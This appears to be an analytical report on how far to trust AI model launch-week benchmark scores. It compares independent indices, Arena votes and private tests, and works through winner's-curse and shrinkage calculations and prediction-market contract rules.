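The CritPt results are from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which describes the test as 71 unpublished physics problems. The same article reports a score of 51 for GPT-5.2 on version 4.0 of the index, but that score is from January, too late to count as a launch score. The index score for Opus 4.7 and the ARC-AGI-2 result for GPT-5.5 are from a late-April issue of the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. The AA-Briefcase ratings date from July 2026, within a day of Kimi K3's launch and about a week after Sol's. They are a private check on those two models, but they came too soon after launch to count as later judgements.

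Seven launches have both a launch result and an exact Arena rank, but the launch results come from several versions of the index, so an average would mean little. Three launches in early September used the same version. Fable 5.1 scored highest, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra, and Arena's voters ranked them in the same order in November. The Arena ranking therefore supports Astra's low launch score, although other tests suggest that the score was a mistake.

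The three CritPt results differ sharply from the arena votes. GPT-5.2 did best on the physics problems and Opus 4.5 worst, but GPT-5.2 ranked more than 60 places below Opus 4.5 in the arena. GPT-5.2's result on this private test suggests that its technical ability was real, although someone who relied on the votes might conclude that its benchmark scores had overstated that ability.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have five rows in this table, and five other developers have one each. These rows show that later measures can contradict each other, but there are far too few to estimate how often a given developer's launch scores are wrong.

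### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But even in the results Moonshot published, on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing, Kimi K3 was behind the leading model, Claude Fable 5, more often than not. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30.

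The selection was also narrow. Twelve of the benchmarks tested vision, twelve tested agentic work, eight tested coding, and three tested knowledge and reasoning. The blogger scaling01 found no tests of long documents or cybersecurity and no serious tests of mathematics, and concluded from the results that Kimi K3 was comparable to American models at coding but not better overall.

Independent results in the first two days were nearly as good. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 third on its index, two points behind Sol. Kimi K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA, with 53%, and second on the private AA-Briefcase, so its high score did not depend on public tests alone. It answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6 (46% against 33%), but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

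Arena's voters also liked Kimi K3. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reports that it scored 1,679 points on the front-end coding leaderboard, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol. A 48-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against Fable 5. On general text questions, Kimi K3 tied with Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

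The cyber assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, published a week after the launch, was much less favourable. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but it achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models managed six and seven.

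These results contradict the headline but not the index, which contained no cyber tests at the time. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, but a difference of more than 11 steps is too large to dismiss for that reason.

scaling01 fitted a curve between Intelligence Index and ECI scores for earlier models to put the two measures on a common scale. The curve gives a predicted ECI of 158.3 for Kimi K3's Intelligence Index score of 57. A preliminary calculation from individual benchmark results gave 155.5, which is 2.8 points lower, or two to three months of progress at the recent rate. The 80% interval for the prediction ran from 154.5 to 162.0, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. The difference looks larger when measured as Kimi K3's delay behind American models, which is about 1.5 months on the Intelligence Index and about five months on the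 ECI.

Later results suggest that Kimi K3's launch position was roughly right. It scored 44 on version 4.3 of the index, the version shown in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*, which put it three points behind Sol, compared with two at launch. On an autumn copy of Arena's text leaderboard, the only entry under the Kimi K3 licence was rated 1501 ± 6. An OpenAI entry with the same price as Sol was rated 1500 ± 5, so the launch-week tie apparently lasted. The independent scores held up well for the tasks they measured, but it was a mistake to treat them as a judgement of the model's overall ability.

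### Comparing benchmarks with votes for thirty models

A larger sample is available for the related question of whether some kinds of model do better on benchmarks than in votes. Thirty models outside Arena's top 15 have both an ECI in Epoch AI's 2026 table and an individual rank on Arena's list of 22 November. The sample excludes the top 15 because the list gives exact ranks only for them and for models that lack cost data, so most recent models have a visible rank only if voters liked them. Including the top 15 would have favoured Anthropic.

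The thirty models are ranked on each measure, and each model's difference is its arena rank minus its ECI rank. A positive difference means that the model ranked higher on benchmarks than with voters. GPT-5.2, for example, is second on the ECI and 12th in the arena, a difference of +10.

| Group | Models | Average difference in places | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | +4.2 | −0.2 to +8.5 |
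| Anthropic | 5 | −4.4 | −10.3 to +1.5 |
| Google | 4 | −3.3 | −8.5 to +2.0 |
| Chinese developers | 8 | −2.5 | −7.8 to +2.8 |
| Open-weight models | 7 | −2.1 | −8.6 to +4.3 |
| Models named mini, nano or Flash | 7 | +3.0 | −2.3 to +8.3 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.73, so benchmarks predict votes fairly well. Every group's interval includes zero. Epoch has added results and refitted the ECI scale over time, so the ECI scores are not the scores models had at launch. The sample also omits some launches. It is useful for choosing which suspicions to test properly, but not for deciding how far to discount a launch score.

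### Open-weight and small models

Open-weight models did slightly better with voters than their benchmark scores predicted. But they fall further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones. These findings are compatible if open-weight models are pleasant to talk to but weaker at unfamiliar technical work. The size and even the direction of any adjustment to their launch-week scores would then depend on what the reader wants the model for.

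The gap also varies widely between open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 ranked eight to ten places higher with voters than on the ECI, while DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked seven places lower. Knowing that a model is open-weight is therefore not enough to predict its gap.

Suspicion of small models is easy to understand. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. As Willison pointed out, this was one point below both GLM-5.2, which is 28 times larger at 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

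This could be a real achievement on the tasks in the index. Small models usually struggle most to remember facts, and the version of the index in use that month gave only 8% of its weight to answering factual questions correctly. The small model may be nearly as good for working with files and tools, but probably not for answering questions about obscure history. Comparing Qwen with GLM-5.2 on factual questions and on private agentic tasks would test this more directly than either total.

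In the sample of thirty, the seven models named mini, nano or Flash ranked on average three places lower with voters than on benchmarks. But five of them came from OpenAI or xAI, whose large models also did worse with voters. OpenAI's four small reasoning models ranked an average of 6.5 places lower with voters, and its four large ones 6.1 places lower. Google's two Flash models ranked an average of 3.5 places higher with voters, and its two Pro models 3.0 places higher. Comparing small and large models from the same developer removes nearly all of the apparent effect of size.

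OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a useful test case because it is fairly small and open-weight. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis found that it beat o3-mini but scored below o4-mini. In the later data, it was slightly behind o3-mini on the ECI (140.6 against 141.4) and 12 places behind it in the arena. This is a small positive gap at most, since the ECI difference is well within the margin of error.

### Heavy reasoning and specialised models

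Extra reasoning raises index scores much more reliably than it wins votes. On version 4.3 of the index, Kimi K3 scored 44 points at maximum effort and 30 at low effort. On Arena's text leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were each rated seven points higher with high effort, which implies that the high-effort version would win about 51% of votes against the same model without high effort.

Arena's November list includes at least nineteen pairs of entries that differ mainly in whether the model reasons at length. The reasoning version ranked higher in twelve pairs and lower in seven, which could easily happen by chance. But the results varied by developer. The reasoning version ranked higher in all eight Claude pairs, while three Qwen reasoning models ranked 23 to 37 places below their non-reasoning counterparts. Long reasoning may make some models' answers slower or stiffer without improving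 them for everyday questions.

A launch score at maximum effort is therefore likely to overstate how much better a model will seem in ordinary conversation, since most chat users never ask physics problems like those in CritPt. The score may still be a fair guide to difficult work, where users are willing to wait.

Specialised models tend to have the opposite problem, because a general index averages their strongest skill with many others. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code has an ECI of 150.1, lower than the 151.4 of Kimi K2.6, which was released two months earlier. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, and it is weak evidence of whether the newer model is better at code. Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 480 billion parameters, ranks 191st on the text leaderboard, while a general Qwen model half its size ranks 136th.

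Some skills don't count towards a general index. Epoch AI leaves out leaderboards with Elo-style ratings, such as Arena's web-development leaderboard, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Kimi K3's best result therefore doesn't count towards its ECI. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering can help, but they only include models with usable scores on at least two benchmarks in the field. For a specialised model, the result on the one benchmark closest to its speciality is often more useful than any index.

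### Patterns by developer

In the sample of thirty, OpenAI's models ranked 4.2 places lower with voters than on benchmarks, while Anthropic's ranked 4.4 places higher. That difference of 8.6 places, with a margin of about ±6.3, is the largest between any two developers with at least four models in the sample. The largest of several differences tends to look impressive through chance alone.

MUFG's copy from April 2026 provides a second date for checking this. Thirteen of its top 26 models also have an ECI in Epoch's table. When those thirteen are ranked on each measure, OpenAI's three models are on average 1.7 places lower with voters than on ECI, and Anthropic's four show no difference. Of the two patterns, only OpenAI's lower standing with voters appears on both dates, and it is weaker in April. The two samples also share several models, so they are not independent.

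The OpenAI pattern, if real, may exist because the company put more work into skills that benchmarks test and voters seldom notice. It doesn't mean that OpenAI inflates its scores. GPT-5.2's first place on CritPt suggests that OpenAI's models really are strong at technical problems that few arena users ask about. GPT-4.1, OpenAI's only model in the sample that doesn't reason before answering, ranked ten places higher with voters than on the ECI.

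Anthropic is the developer whose models are most plausibly underrated at launch, because Claude models do well at long agentic tasks, which general indices gave little weight for a long time. Later specialist tests fit this explanation. On a test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the three best models were Anthropic's, with pass rates of 9.2% to 10.8%, compared with 6% for the best model from another company. Three Claude models also led a Surge AI test of software engineering judgement, scoring 46.1% to 52.2%, compared with 33.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

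Artificial Analysis did not underrate Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. It ranked Opus first and Sonnet second in the week each came out, and both are among the leaders in Surge's tests. Claude Fable 5 also ranked first on its release. In 2026 Artificial Analysis gave agentic work more weight in its Intelligence Index, which may have removed an earlier bias against Claude. Correcting a current launch score based on Anthropic's record in 2024 or 2025 could therefore make it less accurate.

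A model's rank on Arena can depend heavily on the task. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth for text but first on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), 107 points ahead of the next model. OpenAI had no model in the top 15 for text that day, but Epoch AI's *Models* had ranked OpenAI's September release, GPT-6 Astra, first on the ECI.

No developer's record here is consistent enough to justify a standard correction to its launch scores. Astra is the best individual case of a model underrated at launch, but a single model doesn't establish a pattern for OpenAI. Google's four models ranked three places higher with voters than on the ECI. Benchmarks might underrate them, but the sample is small and the interval, −8.5 to +2.0, includes zero.

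### Explanations that overlap

Even a clear difference between groups would be hard to explain, because country, openness, size and budget tend to go together. Dividing the sample of thirty by country and openness shows the problem:

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| American | +0.9 places (21 models) | +1.0 place (1 model) |
| Chinese | −2.0 places (2 models) | −2.7 places (6 models) |

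The numbers differ more between the rows than between the columns, which suggests that country matters more than openness. But the table includes only one American open-weight model and two Chinese closed ones, which is too few to settle the question. The most useful additions would be recent open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia, and more of Alibaba's closed models.

Training budgets also differ between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Its estimates for nine open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, range from 4.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly 7 to 16 times fewer. If open-weight models do badly on unfamiliar tasks, the reason may be smaller training budgets rather than training toward public tests. Comparing open-weight and closed models with similar budgets would help separate the two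 explanations, although many of the estimates are uncertain and most companies don't publish the figures.

Test makers may also favour models they know. They often choose a harness, write prompts and fix bugs while running the models they use every day, so an unfamiliar model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The bias can also work against a familiar model. A test maker who discards every task that Claude solves ends up with a test that is unusually hard for Claude. One check is to ask which models the test maker used while building the test, then see whether rankings change when each model's developer supplies its own harness.

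Patterns look stronger than they are because people remember bad launches better than accurate ones. Llama 4 Maverick damaged Meta's reputation for honest launch scores, but few people remember the launches where the first score was about right. This especially hurts the reputations of developers that release many models. If one launch in ten went badly wrong for every developer, a company with twenty launches would average two famous failures, while a company with five would have a 59% chance of none. The first company would look less trustworthy even though both were equally reliable.

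## Calculating how much of a launch lead to believe

No developer's record justifies a standard correction, but most launch leads should still be adjusted down somewhat, because luck usually helps put a model in first place. A simple statistical calculation can estimate the size of the adjustment, though its inputs are rough.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose five models are equally good, with a true score of 50, and a test measures each with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 52.3 on average, so the top model will look about 2.3 points better than it is, an effect called the winner's curse. The last-place model will look about 2.3 points worse than it is.

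The winner will also lead the runner-up by 1.3 points on average, even though no model is better than any other. If testers repeat the exercise with new tasks, the winner will score 2.3 points lower on average and have only a one in five chance of winning again. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually high or low result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Someone who saw only the two scores might think the developer had exaggerated or the model had got worse.

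The problem grows with the number of competitors. It also affects margins of error. As *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains, an ordinary 95% interval is valid for a model chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because it scored highest. These are the results for equally good models with independent errors:

| Number of models | Average overstatement of the top score (standard error of 2 points) | Chance that the winner's 95% interval contains its true score |
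|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 95% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 88% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 78% |
| 30 | 4.1 points | 47% |

Real models differ in ability, which makes the winner's curse smaller. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in business decisions. They simulated a choice between three options whose true values were evenly spaced. An error in the simulation made the curse seem less than half its real size at some spacings, so Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. With a standard error of 2 points, they work out as follows:

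| True gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement of the top score | Chance that the top scorer is really the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.7 points | 33% |
| 2 points | 1.1 points | 73% |
| 4 points | 0.4 points | 92% |
| 6 points | 0.1 points | 98% |

The right correction therefore depends on how close the other candidates are to the winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a method for calculating the winner's confidence interval that adjusts less when few candidates are close to the top.

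Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks. They drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on that sample, and recorded how much better the winner did on the sample than on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the results. They then scaled the average down, because a full benchmark has more tasks than each sample and so less noise.

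Each benchmark's top score was too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The two largest corrections, 3.86 and 3.1 points, were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the method lowered both to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The scores alone are weak evidence that those seven improvements were real.

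To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose a winner using half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. Longer tests also help, but halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. For a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, they estimate that about 630 tasks would limit the overstatement to one point, and about 2,500 would limit it to half a point.

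### Reporting the best of several runs

Xu and colleagues dealt only with luck in the choice of tasks. A model's score also changes when someone runs the same tasks again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of SWE-bench Verified in each of 12 setups, covering three models. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one setup, but its best run scored 26.4%. A developer who published only that run would have overstated the model's average score by 2.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model's answers repeatable, did not remove the variation.

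In the example of five equally good models, one developer might run the test three times and publish the best score while the others run it once. If every run has an independent error of 2 points, that developer's score is 1.7 points too high on average, and its model comes first 43% of the time (three chances in seven) instead of 20%. If all five developers run the test three times, the top score is 3.5 points too high on average, compared with 2.3 if they each run it once. The true effect is smaller because repeated runs use the same tasks, so any luck in the choice of tasks affects all of them.

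Averaging several benchmarks doesn't remove this kind of bias. If run-to-run noise is 1.5 points on each of nine benchmarks, the average of one run on each has noise of only 0.5 points, because good and bad luck partly cancel. But if a developer reports the best of five runs on every benchmark, each score rises by about 1.7 points, and so does the average. Reporting the best result across effort settings has a similar effect when the settings perform about equally well.

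The same model may come first in repeated runs of a benchmark, but by different margins. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents speed up software, reports three rounds of tests. Hy4-Preview came first in each round and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second, but the lead was 6.7 points in the first round, 3.5 in the second and 8.1 in the third. A reader who saw only the third round would have been right about the winner but probably overestimated its lead.

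The simplest remedy is for developers to publish the average of all their runs and the number of runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

### The shrinkage formula

*Shrinkage* moves a noisy result toward what was expected beforehand, by an amount that depends on the noise. To apply it to a launch, treat the observed lead (x) as the sum of three parts:

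x = true lead + bias + random error

The estimate of the true lead is then:

estimate = m + k × (x − b − m), where k = t² / (t² + s²)

| Term | Meaning | Where a value can come from |
|---|---|---|
| m | The lead expected before seeing the score | The average lead in comparable earlier launches |
| t | How widely true leads vary around m, as a standard deviation | The same launches, after allowing for noise |
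| b | The bias, or how much the score probably overstates the lead (negative if it understates it) | Comparisons with held-out tests |
| s | The typical random error in the observed lead | Disagreement between indices, or between versions of one index |

The formula subtracts the bias, compares the result with the expected lead m, and adds a fraction k of the difference to m. If true leads vary a lot and the measurement is precise, k is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the bias-corrected score. A noisy measurement brings k close to 0 and the estimate close to m.

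In a hypothetical launch, a new model leads its rival by 5 points, with m = 1, b = 1, t = 3 and s = 3.

- Lead after removing the bias: 5 − 1 = 4
- Difference from the expected lead: 4 − 1 = 3
- Fraction to keep: 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5
- Estimated true lead: 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 points

So the reader should believe about half of the announced lead. This estimate has a standard deviation of √k × s, or about 2.1 points. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, there is about an 88% chance that the true lead is above zero, but only about a 41% chance that it is at least 3 points, a threshold that might matter more to someone deciding whether to pay a higher price.

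The next table changes some of the inputs but keeps m = 1 and t = 3:

| Case | x | b | s | k | Estimate | Uncertainty | Chance of a real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 88% |
| More precise measurement | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.9 | Over 99% |
| Saturated index | 5 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 97% |
| Saturated index, models tied | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 83% |

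In the second row, the measurement is so precise that most of the remaining discount is for bias. In the last row, the new model is probably better even though the index shows a tie. The Intelligence Index showed such a tie between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Astra's launch day. A fixed negative b describes saturation only roughly, because saturation hides more of a large lead than of a small one.

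Shrinkage can also change which model looks best. Suppose two new models are compared with the same older one, with m = 1, t = 3 and no bias. The first leads the older model by 6 points on a very noisy test (s = 6), and the second leads it by 4 points on a more precise test (s = 1.5). The estimated leads are 2.0 and 3.4 points respectively, so the model with the smaller observed lead is the better choice.

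Readers don't need to subtract the winner's curse separately when they choose the leader from published scores. The formula already discounts high scores for luck, so subtracting another 2.3 points would count the same luck twice. They do need to correct for choices they can't see. If a developer has published only its best run, for example, the likely gain from that belongs in b.

### Choosing the inputs

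The expected lead depends heavily on which earlier launches the calculation includes. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, twelve models each set a new record on its capabilities index between December 2024 and June 2026. They beat the previous record by 2.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. But this list leaves out every launch that failed to set a record, so it is a poor guide to a typical launch.

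A fairer list from the same data has the 15 main Claude Opus, Claude Fable, Gemini Pro and GPT releases from August 2025 to July 2026, excluding extra versions such as GPT-5.5 Pro. On average, they scored 0.7 points below the record at the time of their release, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and only six beat it. If the first example were in ECI points, the estimate would be 3.1 with m = 2.2 and about 1.6 with m = −0.7.

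These standard deviations can't be used directly for t, because they include measurement error as well as real differences. The error has to come out first:

t² = (standard deviation of observed leads)² − (typical error)²

If observed leads have a standard deviation of 5 points and the typical error is 4, then t = √(25 − 16) = 3.

The earlier launches should also involve models about as close in ability as the ones being compared. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, a simple form of shrinkage removed only 22% of the winner's overstatement, whereas their own method removed about 85%. The simple method probably did worse because it fitted one distribution to all 173 entries, from the weakest to the strongest, although only a few similar models were competing for first place. If true scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the error is 2 points, then k is 0.99 and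 a top score of 79 drops by only 0.3 points, which is about what the simple method subtracted.

A reader can start by estimating s from how much the lead changes between reasonable measures. Astra led Sol by 0, 4 and 6 points on three successive versions of the Intelligence Index, a standard deviation of about 3. This figure is rough because there are only three versions and they share many tests. Repeating one test usually gives a lower standard deviation. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of the same model on an index of coding quality had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. That is a reasonable value for s only if the reader wants to know how the model would do on the same tasks again.

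When two models take the same test, their results on each task give a more precise answer than their two averages do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting this *paired* comparison:

standard error of the lead = √(variance of the task-by-task differences / number of tasks)

Suppose one model solves 300 of 500 tasks and another solves 275, a lead of 5 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the lead is 3.1 points. But if 250 of the tasks were solved by both models, the first alone solved 50 and the second alone solved 25, and the standard error falls to 1.7 points. Readers can do the second calculation only if the tester publishes results for each task.

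Tests with AI graders need a larger s. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications because they ignored the choice of grading model and the wording of its prompt. The correct standard errors were about two to three times as large. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this, because every task goes through the same grader.

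The bias, b, is the hardest input to estimate. Only the difference in inflation between the two models' scores matters, since a lead isn't affected if both scores are 4 points too high. On the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, for example, the gap between the public and private halves was 3.6 points larger for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. Chance could explain much of that difference, so when estimating an OpenAI model's lead over an Anthropic model on the public half, it would be safer to set b below 3.6 and give it a wide margin of error.

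### Where the formula fails

The first example treats b = 1 as known, when it could easily be −2 or 4. If the uncertainty in b has a standard deviation u, it can be added to the noise:

k = t² / (t² + s² + u²)

With u = 3, k drops from 0.5 to 0.33, the estimate from 2.5 points to 2.0, and the chance of a real lead from 88% to 79%. This works if mistakes about b are equally likely in either direction, but not if the reader has estimated b from the wrong group of models. Even an accurate average for open-weight models can be badly wrong for a particular one, since their gaps vary so much.

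Errors shared between benchmarks are another problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability even if each benchmark has flaws. That is true if the flaws are unrelated. For n benchmarks with equal errors, the error of their average is:

error of one benchmark × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

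Here r is the correlation between the errors. With nine benchmarks and an error of 6 points on each, the average has an error of 2.0 points if r is 0, but 3.7 points if r is 0.3. With the other inputs from the first example, the estimated lead falls from 3.1 points to 2.2. Errors might be correlated, for example, because several benchmarks use the same harness or because a developer trained its model on similar tasks.

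Similar questions within a benchmark have the same effect. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems made from templates, each of which can produce many versions of the same question. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about equally wide, so with 10 templates it contained the correct score only 51% of the time. A reader who took s from that interval would have believed far too much of a lead.

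The formula can also discount a real breakthrough too heavily. If the observed lead in the first example were 15 points instead of 5, the estimate would be 7.5. But with those inputs, a lead that large should occur only about once in 900 launches, so it is more likely that the launch was unlike the earlier ones or that the comparison is flawed. Both explanations apply to the 92-point difference between Astra and Sol that many reports gave for ARC-AGI-3. The reports mixed two harnesses, but Astra was still far ahead when the harness was the same.

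One solution is to allow for two kinds of launch. Suppose that 90% are ordinary, with t = 3, and 10% are jumps, with t = 10. After an observed lead of 15 points, the chance that the launch was a jump rises from 10% to about 69%, and the estimated lead becomes 11.3 points instead of 7.5. For an observed lead of 5 points, the estimate is 2.6 instead of 2.5. This method still discounts ordinary leads by about half, but it discounts exceptional ones less. However, someone has to decide how common jumps are, with few past examples to go on.

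Even for ordinary launches, people can reasonably disagree about what to expect beforehand. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's work, objected that it wasn't obvious which prior expectation to use. This problem has no general solution, but repeating the calculation with other plausible values shows how much the choice matters. If a clear lead becomes roughly even odds, the launch score alone can't settle which model is better.

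A fixed discount for each developer avoids this work, but it is less accurate and creates bad incentives. Suppose readers subtract 3 points from every lead a company announces because its past scores were too high by that amount. If the company starts testing its models honestly and announces a true lead of 3 points, readers will conclude that it has no lead. They will reach the right answer only if it keeps inflating its scores by 3 points, so the company gains nothing by becoming honest. Meanwhile, a rival without that reputation can inflate its scores and face no discount.

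Discounting every lead by a fixed percentage has a similar fault, because the right fraction to keep depends on how precisely the lead was measured. In the table of examples, that fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when only the precision of the measurement improves. A company that pays for more runs and longer tests should therefore get a smaller discount than one that publishes a single score, whatever their past records.

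A fairer discount depends on how the company produced the score. An unreported number of runs, an undisclosed harness or a lack of held-out results justifies a larger s, or a larger b if the omission probably favours the new model. The company can then reduce the discount at its next launch by publishing the missing information.

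## Using launch-week numbers in forecasts and published evaluations

Discounting a launch lead helps a reader decide which of two models is probably better. Forecasters use the same scores to predict which company will top a leaderboard on a given date, or to estimate how fast the best models are improving or how many months one group of developers trails another. A score can be good enough for one of these purposes and misleading for the others.

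### Predicting which developer will lead

In November 2026, models from at least three companies each ranked first on a different measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, put Anthropic's model first on the Intelligence Index with 65 points. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks. They called Google's Gemini 4 Neon "still overrated" in the same week that it entered Arena's text leaderboard in third place.

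A *prediction market* avoids this argument by naming one leaderboard. It sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 66 cents implies a chance of roughly 66%. Many contracts on the best AI model use Arena's text leaderboard, but they read it differently. The table compares Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* and Robinhood's *Best AI this week* with two Polymarket contracts. Those are Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 14?* and an older one whose rules appear in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*

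| Contract | Winner | Style adjustment | If there is a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, top model | Model with the best possible rank | Not stated | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Robinhood, end of 2025 | Model with the best possible rank | Off | Every contract loses |
| Robinhood, 20 June 2026 | Model with the best possible rank | Off | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
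| Polymarket, end of 2025 | Company with the highest score | On | Alphabetical order of companies |
| Polymarket, 14 September 2026 | Model with the highest rank | Off | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order |

The rule for ties matters because models can share the best possible rank, as Gemini 4 Argon and the lower-scoring Claude Opus 5.5 did on the default leaderboard of 22 October. If the unadjusted leaderboard had shown the same result at the deadline, Gemini would have won under Robinhood's June 2026 terms, but no model would have won under its terms for the end of 2025.

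The list of named outcomes can matter just as much. Soon after Claude Fable 5.1 came out, Polymarket gave it a 66% chance of leading on 14 September and gave "Other" 35%. The site's commentary attributed the 35% to possible announcements by competitors and revisions of benchmarks. But "Other" also covered Claude Fable 5, which was not a named outcome. On 7 September, IT之家 listed Fable 5 first on the default leaderboard, three points ahead of Fable 5.1. A trader who bet on Fable 5.1 could therefore have lost even if an Anthropic model led. Traders had staked only $8,537 on this market, so its prices were weak evidence of informed opinion.

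Two other contracts show that the wording can differ greatly from the question people have in mind. Kalshi (2024) offered one on the "difference in capability" between OpenAI's and Google's best models, measured in Elo points. Another Kalshi contract was on whether a developer would rank first on any day before a deadline, so a lucky first rating could be enough to win it, even if later votes lowered the model's rating.

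Prediction-market prices are weak evidence of a model's general quality. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported in mid-October that Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the month's best model, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. OpenAI's odds were that low even though its GPT-6 Astra had ranked first on the ECI in September.

For a more distant deadline, models that don't exist yet matter more than the current scores. If new leaders appeared on Arena's text leaderboard at a constant rate, one every 35 days on average, the current leader's chance of still being first after t days would be e^(−t/35), or 67% after two weeks, 42% after 30 days and 8% after 90. On the ECI, Epoch AI found a median lead of about seven weeks, which implies a 28% chance of lasting 90 days if the rate is again constant. A company is more likely than a single model to stay first, because its own next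 model may take over, as Gemini 4 Carbon did from Gemini 4 Argon.

Kalshi offers contracts on which company will lead the coding average of LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions. They settle on the leaderboard at 10 a.m. on 31 December 2026 and ignore later revisions. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led by two points and that traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance of winning. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, largely because OpenAI might release a new coding model by December. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would lead, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. One such company, Abacus.AI, was already fifth with a modified version of Kimi K3.

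### Fitting a trend with a provisional score at the end

A new record is always the last point on a graph of progress, where an error has the most influence on the slope. For an ordinary straight-line fit:

change in slope = error in the newest score × (newest date − average date) / sum of squared distances from the average date

Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 models that had set ECI records since September 2024. Claude Fable 5, the newest, came out 276 days after the average date, and the squared distances add up to about 452,000. An error of 3 points in its score would change the slope by 3 × 276 / 452,000 points a day, or 0.7 points a year. The influence is far greater in a short series. The table repeats the calculation for the last five records alone:

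| Models in the fit | Points per year | Without Claude Fable 5 | Effect of a 3-point error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 records | 14.2 | 14.0 | 0.7 points per year |
| Last five records | 16.7 | 18.6 | 5.1 points per year |

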